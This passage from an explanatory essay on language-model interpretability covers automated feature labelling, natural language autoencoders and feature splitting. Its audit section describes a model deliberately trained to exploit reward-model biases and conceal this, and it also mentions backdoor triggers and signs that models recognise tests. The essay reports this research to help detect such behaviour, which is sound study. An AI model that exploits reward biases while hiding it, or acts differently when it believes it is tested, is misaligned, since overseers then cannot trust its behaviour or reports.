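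The labels also depended on which passages the explainer saw. Labels based on only the strongest examples tended to be precise but miss much of what the feature responds to, while some based on examples from the whole range were too broad to be meaningful. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, use the term "missed context" for a label that leaves out a topic, field or tone that all the passages share. "Latin words" would be such a label. Their software compares labels from three explainers, along with three kinds of score, to help human researchers decide which of 16,384 features to inspect. Disagreement between explainers is a useful warning, but explainers that all lack the same knowledge may agree on the same broad label.

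### Labels based on what a feature does

A feature can have a simple effect even when its cause is complicated. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple description, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. For features like this, they suggest describing the effect on the output instead of the inputs.

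Describing features by their effects could become more important as models improve. To describe what activates a feature, an explainer has to approximate all the computation that leads up to it, and Paulo and colleagues expect this to be difficult when a very capable model is working on a hard problem. They think the effects of some features might remain easy to describe.

To score such a label, they strengthen the feature while the model writes and then check whether the resulting text makes the label easier to guess:

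score = average of [ log p(label | text with the feature strengthened) − log p(label | ordinary text) ]

Here *p* is the probability that the scorer gives the label after reading the text. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure than those with high scores. So some features that look meaningless from their inputs have a readable effect.

Researchers can also read a feature's effects without an explainer. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use logit weights, as Bricken and colleagues did, to find the tokens each feature promotes. They look for features whose top tokens are close variants of one another, such as "trust", "Trust" and "distrust". About a quarter of the features they tested in two Gemma 2 models qualified. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost zero in the early layers to more than half in the last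 one. These shares depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the effects are real. They paired qualifying features with similar non-qualifying ones and switched each off separately. Switching off the qualifying feature changed the top token's score more in at least 88% of pairs in every layer they tested.

This approach would probably label A/1/1544, the Base64 feature that needed Chen's expertise, only as "Base64", because all three Base64 features in that dictionary promote plausible Base64 tokens such as "zf" and "Gp".

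*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates a label from the feature's own representation rather than from passages or output tokens. Natural language autoencoders use a similar idea to translate whole activations into prose.

### Labelling by experiment

A person who is unsure about a feature can write a new sentence and see whether it activates the feature. Bricken suggested to Patel that a model could do the same by editing text, predicting whether the feature will be active, and searching for what changes its activation. Two models could also debate a label and settle the dispute by testing edits. This works because a trained model always computes the same activations from the same text, so a test shows whether each prediction was right.

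Bills and colleagues had already tried a simple version. They asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to a label, ran these through the model under study and had GPT-4 revise the label based on the activations, which raised the scores. In 2024, Shaham and colleagues built MAIA, an agent (a model that chooses its own steps and uses tools) that runs repeated experiments to find the best label for a neuron in a vision model. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent to explain the features of language models.

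More recent agents have more ways to experiment. The labelling agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) can generate, refine and rank hypotheses about features of Gemma 2 2B, and it can run Python code. DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output* (2026), maintains three hypotheses for each feature, covering what activates it, how it affects the output, and how the two are connected. After each round, the agent decides which hypothesis to revise and whether to try new text or intervene on the feature. It also stores successful revisions as general skills to use on later features.

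An agent can test a label only on the cases it comes up with. EleutherAI, an AI research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop". A model that writes its own test passages might write many with "don't stop" and never try "won't stop". All its predictions could then be correct even though the label is too narrow. Detecting a label that is too broad requires text that fits the label but does not activate the feature. To check whether a label identifies the right words precisely enough, EleutherAI suggests replacing the tokens that activate the feature with synonyms that do not. For a specialist feature, finding the right synonyms may take specialist knowledge.

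### An agent working on the Base64 feature

To label A/1/1544 correctly, an agent would first have to notice that the label "Base64" does not explain why the feature is inactive on many Base64 strings. A scoring test of ordinary text would probably not reveal this, because hardly any of that text is Base64. The agent would then have to look for what the active strings have in common.

Chen's clue was the encoding of a run of spaces. A model might find the answer because it can partly read Base64 without help. In October 2025, *Base64Bench* tested this on 1,700 strings of 34 kinds, from common words to long random keys. Each model had to encode and decode strings without using tools or reasoning before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with perfect answers 75.9% of the time, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 73.7% and GPT-5 with 65.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises to 91.6% if answers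 at least 95% similar to the correct one also count.

The models did worse on longer and more random strings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded random strings of about 130 characters 58% of the time. Common words and technical text such as error messages and shell commands were much easier, and all but the smallest models encoded them well. This helps with A/1/1544, whose strings mostly contain program code. These figures probably understate what models can do in late 2026. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark left out several Claude models, including Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, that refused the task or set off safety filters too often.

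After noticing the pattern, an agent that can run Python code can use a decoder for the rest. A passage may begin partway through a group of four characters, so the agent would have to try four starting points and keep the most readable result, which makes chance successes more likely.

Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable ASCII characters. Twelve characters of Base64 hold nine bytes, so the probability that random data would decode entirely to printable characters is (95/256)⁹, or about 1 in 7,500. Trying four starting points raises it to about 1 in 1,900. A single readable passage of this length is therefore good evidence, and a dozen would be overwhelming.

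Readable passages would still fit several labels. The feature might respond to ASCII, to human-readable text of any kind, or only to the encoded spaces that gave Chen his clue. The agent could distinguish these by encoding new material in Base64 and checking which strings activate the feature. Each of the last four columns in the table below gives the prediction from one label.

| What the Base64 string contains | "Any Base64" | "Encoded runs of spaces" | "Encoded ASCII" | "Encoded readable text" |
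|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indented program code | active | active | active | active |
| Code with no spaces | active | inactive | active | active |
| A photograph | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Random bytes that all begin with a zero bit | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| Chinese prose | active | inactive | inactive | active |

The Chinese prose is useful because its Base64 follows different patterns from that of ASCII text, though both are equally readable once decoded. The patterns differ because UTF-8, the usual encoding for Chinese on the internet, starts every byte of a Chinese character with a 1 bit, while ASCII bytes start with a 0. The agent should try several strings of each kind, because a feature's activity varies from token to token.

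Designing this table took some knowledge of character codes. This is also specialist knowledge, but textbooks and programming forums cover it widely, so a current model would very likely have it. If an agent like DAFI stored a general skill from this case, such as running strange-looking strings through common decoders, the next feature of this kind would be easier to interpret.

### Concepts without a name

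Models are well placed to label features like A/1/1544, which require knowledge that few people have. They may have an even greater advantage with features that draw on several specialisms. A model that has read both COBOL manuals and Danish tax law might label a feature that would otherwise require a programmer and a lawyer to work together. The explainer would need longer passages than Paulo and colleagues gave theirs, which would take more compute but no new method.

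A model's broad training helps much less with a regularity that nobody has described. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that a neuron might represent a concept that people do not understand or have words for, and that some behaviour may be too complex for any short description. A more capable explainer solves neither problem if the label must be a brief phrase in ordinary language.

Even if nobody had ever heard of ASCII, an agent that runs experiments might still partly explain feature A/1/1544. By comparing strings that activate the feature with strings that do not, the agent could find that in the active ones, every fourth character, counting from the right starting point, is a capital letter or one of the letters a to f. In other Base64, only about half of the characters in those positions are. A label stating this rule would be true, would use only ordinary words and might predict the feature's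 activity quite well. But a reviewer would not learn from it that the strings contain readable text.

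## The view that activations can be translated directly into prose

Automated labelling starts from a dictionary, so it cannot label concepts the dictionary lacks, such as some London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet. Another approach is to train a language model to read a whole activation, without a dictionary, and describe it in ordinary prose. Nobody then has to study example passages and recognise what they have in common.

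### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as what language the text is in. Researchers train it on activations for which they already know some answers. For instance, they might tell a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to report that topic.

Oracles are less useful for rare knowledge because someone has to think of the question. Before Chen tried the decoder, nobody on his team had a reason to ask whether a string encoded ASCII. The oracles also make things up, and the question itself can give them material for a false answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that rewording a question shifted their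 scores by about 10%. When the team asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

The paper, which Anthropic published in May 2026, is mainly about the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that needs no questions. An NLA consists of two models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that text alone. The text is a few paragraphs of English, rather than the list of feature strengths that a sparse autoencoder produces.

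One round of training goes like this:

1. Run the model under study on some text and record its activation *h* at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Insert *h* into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place where the numbers for an ordinary token would go. The verbalizer, which began as a copy of the model under study, writes an explanation of four or five short passages.
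3. Give the explanation to the reconstructor, which began as a copy of the same model's earlier layers. It computes a new activation, *ĥ*.
4. Adjust both models to reduce the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*.

The reconstruction loss is the average of that distance over many activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

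Here *h̄* is the average activation. The reconstructor's FVE is 0 if it always outputs the average and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. If always outputting the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

The verbalizer and reconstructor do not train well if they start as plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The team therefore gave both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and described what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this warm start, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

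Reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely, then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer's reward is higher when the reconstructor gets closer to the original activation. This reward doesn't require readable English, and in early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. To discourage this, the team added a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its warm-start style. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

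The method takes a lot of compute. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The finished verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and the team considers it impractical to explain every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Starting with the model's own knowledge

NLAs are interesting for rare knowledge because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it explains. If the model has learned about Base64 or Danish tax law, its verbalizer starts with the same knowledge. Even the most capable model available, which has no larger model to explain it, can have such a verbalizer.

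Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found some evidence that an NLA can bring out knowledge a model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period a piece of prose dates from, and the native language of someone writing in English. They worded each question in 32 ways, and under almost every wording the model answered more accurately from NLA explanations of a few of its own activations than from the text itself.

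Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. So an ordinary expert reader, if one exists, can make the NLA unnecessary. The result matters most for a model that knows more than any available reader.

Even a perfect copy might be unable to put some of its knowledge into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. A model may respond to the trigger without being able to describe it, although other methods can detect the trigger inside the model. A model might likewise be unable to describe a regularity that nobody has described before.

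An NLA explanation also describes only one activation at one token, while a feature label has to cover every text on which the feature is active. To label A/1/1544 with an NLA, a researcher would still have to compare explanations for Base64 strings that activate the feature with explanations for strings that do not.

### What audits with NLAs have found

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes replied to prompts written entirely in English in Russian or another foreign language. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka, but the NLA explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began using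 it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

This made the team suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Nobody had needed to recognise a pattern in advance, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question to an activation oracle that would have led them to these examples.

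The researchers also tested an explanation by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the explanation's references to rabbits into references to mice, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd. The explanation had therefore captured something that influences the output.

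A more demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models.

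According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text revealed individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

This closely resembles the problem of rare knowledge. The Oxford paper was invented, so no outside expert could have recognised it, and the NLA's training text did not include it. The verbalizer could name the paper because its weights came from the misaligned model. But the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. The choice of layer also mattered a great deal, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models. Agents that could search the documents about the Oxford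 paper did well without an NLA.

Anthropic also reports that the explanations showed signs of Claude recognising that it was being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, against less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks this difference, but point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would give the same results as a belief about being tested.

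### Why reconstruction tolerates false details

NLA explanations often contain confabulations, which are false details in fluent text. In the rabbit example, an explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another explanation, for a text about Korean historical records, named a specific source that the text did not mention.

Training does not reliably remove such errors, because an explanation affects the reward only through *ĥ*, the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. A true explanation and a false one get the same reward if they lead to the same *ĥ*. A false detail can even improve the reconstruction. If the verbalizer tends to name some Korean king whenever a text is about Korean history, the reconstructor may learn from these explanations to treat any such name as a sign of Korean history, and leaving the name out would then make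 the reconstruction worse.

Šekrst and Geld describe this as the difference between identifying a state and explaining it. They imagine someone explaining a state by claiming that it responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, the second could be false or missing without much effect on the score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones, as one would expect if false details carry useful hints.

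Two researchers tested how much reconstruction depends on the descriptions being true by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, from two different warm starts. For one, Claude described the passages as usual, and for the other, they told Claude to write statements that were related to each passage but entirely false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims that each NLA made about 1,000 new passages.

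| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reached almost the same FVE as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA trained only on the final part of Claude's normal descriptions, which covers that last word, still reached an FVE of 0.67.

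This was a small model with a fifth of the usual training documents. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more reliable. About 64% of its claims about themes are plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. But its FVE is lower, at 0.61, so FVE is a poor guide to which NLA to trust.

### One changed claim

For rare knowledge, the important question is whether reconstruction can detect a single wrong detail in an otherwise good explanation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using explanations from 40 conversations. The NLA's own reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each of two competing explanations, and the test selected the explanation whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation.

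The correct explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another model then rewrote each explanation to falsify one, two or four claims while keeping nearly all the wording, in one case changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat these altered versions only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When a single claim was false, it won 60% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73%, so that result could be due to chance.

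The reconstructor's error, measured as the angle between the real and rebuilt activations, depended more on wording than on truth. A single false claim increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

This judge had advantages over a human reader because it had trained alongside the verbalizer and could compare its results with the real activation. But Denamganaï also had to assume that the original explanations were true. This kind of NLA often confabulates, so some comparisons were probably between two false statements, which would pull the result towards 50%.

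Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar result by changing, one at a time, 1,517 specific claims in the explanations of a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because a control test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

Dingeto also tried to read the information directly from the activations with simple predictors. These recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject, so many details may be missing from the activation. If so, a better verbalizer could not recover them from the same activation, no matter how much knowledge it contained.

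The evidence is mixed on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). They also examined four NLAs released by Anthropic and found that the input text did not support, or directly contradicted, 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims.

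Although these explanations were mostly false, they conveyed a fairly accurate general impression of the original text. A separate model that saw only the explanations correctly answered about 79% to 86% of questions about the text's topic, tone or grammar.

### Proposed repairs

Between July and November 2026, researchers proposed several ways to reduce confabulation. Dingeto proposed changing the model under study instead of the verbalizer. His method, RECAP, trains the model alongside simple predictors that have to recover chosen facts from its activations, which pushes the model to keep those facts easy to read. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, separate predictors could then detect the chosen words much more reliably, but a new verbalizer still stated them correctly less than half the time. Someone also has to choose the facts beforehand, so RECAP is better suited to a list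 of known dangers than to a pattern nobody has thought of.

Lek and colleagues change the reward. If an explanation narrows an activation down to two opposite possibilities, the best single guess is halfway between them, which may be no better than a guess made without the explanation. In that case, the usual reward gives no credit for ruling out everything else. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. The explanation can now earn credit for helping to decide between possibilities. The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

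| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | none tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations remained about as informative as before. This is a real improvement, but most claims still lacked support.

Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of activations from earlier tokens. For the last 50 rounds of training, they also had a language model reward true claims about the text and penalize false ones. The explanations became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. But when they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. Vagueness would be a serious problem for features that require rare knowledge, because "encoded data" is less likely to be wrong than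 "Base64 that encodes ASCII text" but much less useful.

Denamganaï suggests training NLAs to favour true accounts over closely matched false ones. This targets the problem more directly, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

### When the important content is one technical detail

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA explanations for their themes. They give a specific claim more weight when it recurs across several tokens, and they look for independent evidence before relying on it. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, recurring claims were more likely to be true.

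For A/1/1544, reading for themes would probably produce only the label "Base64", without Chen's detail that the strings encode ASCII. The recurrence rule might help here, because the same detail could appear at many tokens of a long string. It would not help with a detail that matters at only one token. One change in Denamganaï's false accounts was from "requests.get" to "requests.post". In Python, the first normally fetches data from a server and the second sends data to it. A reviewer would care a great deal about this difference, but changes of this size hardly affected the reconstruction.

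Šekrst and Geld object that the advice works best where people need it least, because researchers can verify an explanation of ordinary behaviour by other means but usually have no independent record of a hidden aim. This objection is weaker for technical details that researchers can test quickly, for example by running a Base64 decoder. Even a tool that gets most of these details wrong could supply useful leads.

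Nobody appears to have tested an NLA on Base64 or other encoded text, or asked specialists to grade its explanations of material from their own field. The closest test, by Bazzani and Mossing, used mathematics. They had Qwen3-8B answer problems without written working, then checked whether the NLA's explanation mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula, which relates the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. Scores rose early in training and then fell, even though reconstruction continued to improve. An explanation could also get credit for naming a plausible technique that the model had not used.

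A Base64 test would be easier to score, because researchers could encode different kinds of material themselves and check whether the NLA's explanations distinguish them.

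## The view that coarse labels and novelty flags are enough

In his first replies to Patel, Bricken suggested two measures that don't require a better reader, human or machine. One was to merge the three Base64 features into a single "Base64" feature and stop there. The other was to treat a feature that becomes active for the first time as a warning, even if no one can name it. If these measures are enough, most features that require rare expert knowledge can stay unread.

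The argument for merging is that a rough description often tells a reviewer most of what she needs. Bricken told Patel that just seeing a feature respond to one particular kind of output "gets you a lot of the way there". He had earlier applied the same idea to superhuman models, arguing that if a model's thinking consists of associations built on other associations, researchers should be able to make sense of it at a more general level. He compared this to a chess player who can explain the reasons for a superhuman move. Patel replied that a readable description at that level might not exist, and that a sparse autoencoder might not find it even if it did.

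### How features split

Merging reverses feature splitting. Bricken explained splitting to Patel with the example of a small dictionary that has one feature for birds and a larger dictionary that has separate features for ravens, eagles and sparrows. The narrow features point in roughly the same direction as the broad one.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that this happens because the model has an idealised set of very specific features and packs those with similar effects on the output close together. For instance, a model may have many features for full stops in different contexts. Nearly all of them should promote a space followed by a capital letter, so they produce similar activity in the neurons. A dictionary too small to list them all covers roughly the same contexts with broader features. If this is right, a small dictionary is a summary of a large one, and choosing the correct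 size matters less than it seems.

They traced some of these splits in technical writing. They compared each pair of features on the tokens where at least one was active, and linked the pair if the similarity of their activations was above about 0.4, where 1 means identical. One feature in the dictionary of 512 is active mainly on "the" in mathematical prose and promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A narrower version in the dictionary of 16,384 is active on "the" in writing about machine learning and promotes "dataset" and "classifier". An even larger dictionary has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

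A reader who stopped at the broad feature would have a correct label and would miss only the subject, but in other cases the broad feature is misleading. The small dictionaries contain features that are active on a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word, wherever it appears. Larger dictionaries revealed many "P" features, each with its own context and its own predictions. Before that, the single-token features looked like a fault, because the model can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without using these neurons. The label "the letter P" was true of the broad feature but didn't show what the model was using the neurons for.

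### From biology to anthrax

Feature splitting also lets researchers search for a feature with less work. Bricken described a hypothetical model with 1,000 neurons and a researcher who wants to know whether it has an anthrax feature. A dictionary of 2,000 features might contain a biology feature but nothing narrower, and the anthrax feature might appear only in a dictionary of a million.

The researcher would find the direction of the biology feature in the small dictionary, then train a finer dictionary only on activations where that direction is active. She would repeat the process on the most promising new features, rather than learning all million. Computer scientists call this depth-first search because it follows one branch to the bottom before trying others.

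Bricken did not calculate how much reading this would save, but the table estimates it from his numbers. It assumes that the million fine features divide evenly among the 2,000 coarse ones, 500 to each, and that the researcher reads every coarse label first.

| Search | Coarse labels to read | Fine labels to read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One branch | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
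| Ten branches | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| One hundred branches | 2,000 | 50,000 | 52,000 |

At one minute per label, one person would need more than eight working years to read the full dictionary, but about a week to read the single branch. A researcher who was unsure where anthrax belonged and searched a hundred branches would still read only about a twentieth of the labels.

The saving depends on knowing what to look for. Bricken presented the method for people seeking specific features, and anyone worried about anthrax would think to start with biology. Nobody on his team was looking for ASCII text inside Base64. They could have searched the Base64 branch quickly, but they would have had no particular reason to, and they would still have needed someone like Chen to recognise what they found.

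### Features that do not form a tree

The search also assumes that each narrow feature sits below the broad feature where people would expect to find it. Patel doubted this because a model that distinguishes kinds of Base64 does not organise things as people do. Douglas asked what would happen if the anthrax feature were somewhere below coffee cans. Bricken said he would be very surprised if the anthrax direction had nothing in common with the biology direction, but he agreed that researchers would have to check.

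His own team had already found that the structure was "more complex than a tree". In the technical-writing example, features in one dictionary both split and merged to form the features of the next.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain why merging happens. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. Because training penalises feature activity, it favours the nine combinations even if the model itself handles colour and shape separately.

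The team looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 entries. It split each feature into about four broader components on average. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, included components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the components captured only 55% of the variation in the directions.

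This is fairly good news for a guided search, because a feature with several parents can be reached from any of them. Someone could find Einstein through either science or Germany. Some parents were odd. The feature for the Android operating system had a parent for Californian cities, and the one for rugby had a parent for words starting with R, but both also had sensible parents, such as mobile phones and sports.

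Features with no parent are a bigger problem. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the larger dictionary, 657 features, or 43%, had a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller one. Adding these features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, which suggests that they carried information it lacked. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3.

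If an important feature is one of these, the coarse dictionary offers no obvious place to start. The 0.7 cut-off is stricter than Bricken's search needs, since the anthrax direction only has to point partly towards biology. A looser cut-off would reach more features but also add more unrelated ones to read.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete set of basic features, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task. They studied only two fairly small models and no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. Their advice is compatible with using coarse labels, but it counts against treating a coarse dictionary as a complete summary, because some of the content is missing.

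### Holes in broad features

A broad feature may be inactive on text that clearly fits its label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced many of these failures to narrower features that activate instead, and named the effect feature absorption.

One study tested features on naming the first letter of a word, a task where the right answer is never in doubt. In one dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often the word starts with S when the feature is active with the share of S words that activate it, is 0.81 out of a possible 1. Yet the feature is inactive on "short", a word the model can spell. Feature 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", is active instead.

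The team then tested whether feature 1085 was indicating an initial S in place of the other feature. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". When they first removed the part of its direction that indicates an initial S, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the feature for "short" was also passing the information that the word begins with S to the rest of the model.

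The penalty on activity makes this arrangement profitable. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. There are two ways to describe the word "short" perfectly:

- Two separate features, each with strength 1, incur a penalty of λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ.
- One feature pointing halfway between the two directions needs a strength of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ.

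The second option uses fewer active features and reconstructs the input equally well. But it works only if the general S feature is inactive on "short", since otherwise the sum would contain the S direction twice.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four invented features. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one occurred only in the presence of another, the autoencoder's unit for the broader feature stopped firing whenever the narrower one was active. They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several narrow features absorb the broad one together or where the broad one is still weakly active. They measured absorption only for spelling,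 so the rate for subjects like biology could be quite different.

Absorption is a problem for anyone who plans to monitor only a few broad features. A "biology" feature that scores well on ordinary biology could be inactive on the one passage about anthrax because a narrower feature activates instead. Merging features by hand fixes this only if the researcher knows which ones to merge, which is sometimes easy. In another Gemma dictionary, the feature for L had split into one for capital L and one for lower-case l, and a classifier did noticeably better with both features than with one. But few people would think to merge a feature labelled "short" with one for "starts with S".

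Absorption should affect guided search less. A small dictionary has fewer narrow features that could absorb anything, and Bricken proposed looking for activity in the direction of the biology feature, which other features can also produce. The "short" feature had only about a fifth of the main feature's similarity to the S direction, but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Measuring activation along that direction would therefore probably have detected "short". Chanin and colleagues trained simple classifiers that work roughly this way, and these outperformed the dictionary features in every case. But training them required words with known first letters, and a researcher would need similar examples for every concept she wanted to detect.

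### Splits that look arbitrary

Some splits seem to have no meaning. Kim and colleagues describe "incoherent splitting", in which two features divide a single concept along an arbitrary line. For instance, two features might each respond to some mathematical terms, with no discernible difference between the two sets. Tests of one feature at a time miss the problem, because each feature looks fine on its own and a label such as "mathematical terms" may score well on both. In their software, researchers therefore compare similar features in pairs.

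Merging features that have no discernible difference is harmless only when the split between them is arbitrary. An annotator cannot always tell an arbitrary split from one that reflects knowledge she lacks. Before Chen recognised the encoded spaces, his colleagues could see no reason why A/1/1544 was active on some Base64 strings and inactive on others. A careful annotator could have called this split incoherent and merged the features.

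Comparing what the features do is a partial check. If two features promote the same next tokens, and switching off either one has the same effect in the same context, merging them is unlikely to hide much about the model's behaviour. This check would not have settled the Base64 case, because all three features promote plausible Base64 tokens.

### Dictionaries that keep both levels

A researcher does not have to choose between broad and narrow features if one dictionary can hold both. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, one inside another like Russian dolls. For Bricken's example, a researcher could use sizes of 2,000, 30,000 and 1,000,000. The first 2,000 features would have to rebuild the activations alone, then the first 30,000, and then the full million. Training would minimise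 the sum of the three errors:

‖x − x̂₂₀₀₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₃₀₀₀₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₀₀₀₀₀₀‖²

Here each *x̂* is the activation rebuilt from that many features, and a separate rule limits how many can be active. Training discourages a broad feature from staying inactive on a case that a narrow feature further down the list covers, because the smallest dictionary has to rebuild that case without the narrow feature.

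The team illustrates the problem with a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 features, one feature is active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Sue" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature is inactive on "Lily", because a feature for that name has absorbed it. Someone reading the larger dictionary might conclude that the model does not treat Lily as a girl's name.

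On artificial data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary autoencoder produced such holes, while the Matryoshka version kept the broad features active. On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 features active per token on average, Matryoshka dictionaries had much less absorption but reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately. They also did better on tests of detecting or erasing a concept, and as dictionaries grew, their performance often held steady or improved while that of other designs declined. Bussmann and colleagues take this as a sign that other faults of sparse autoencoders may be easier to fix than people thought.

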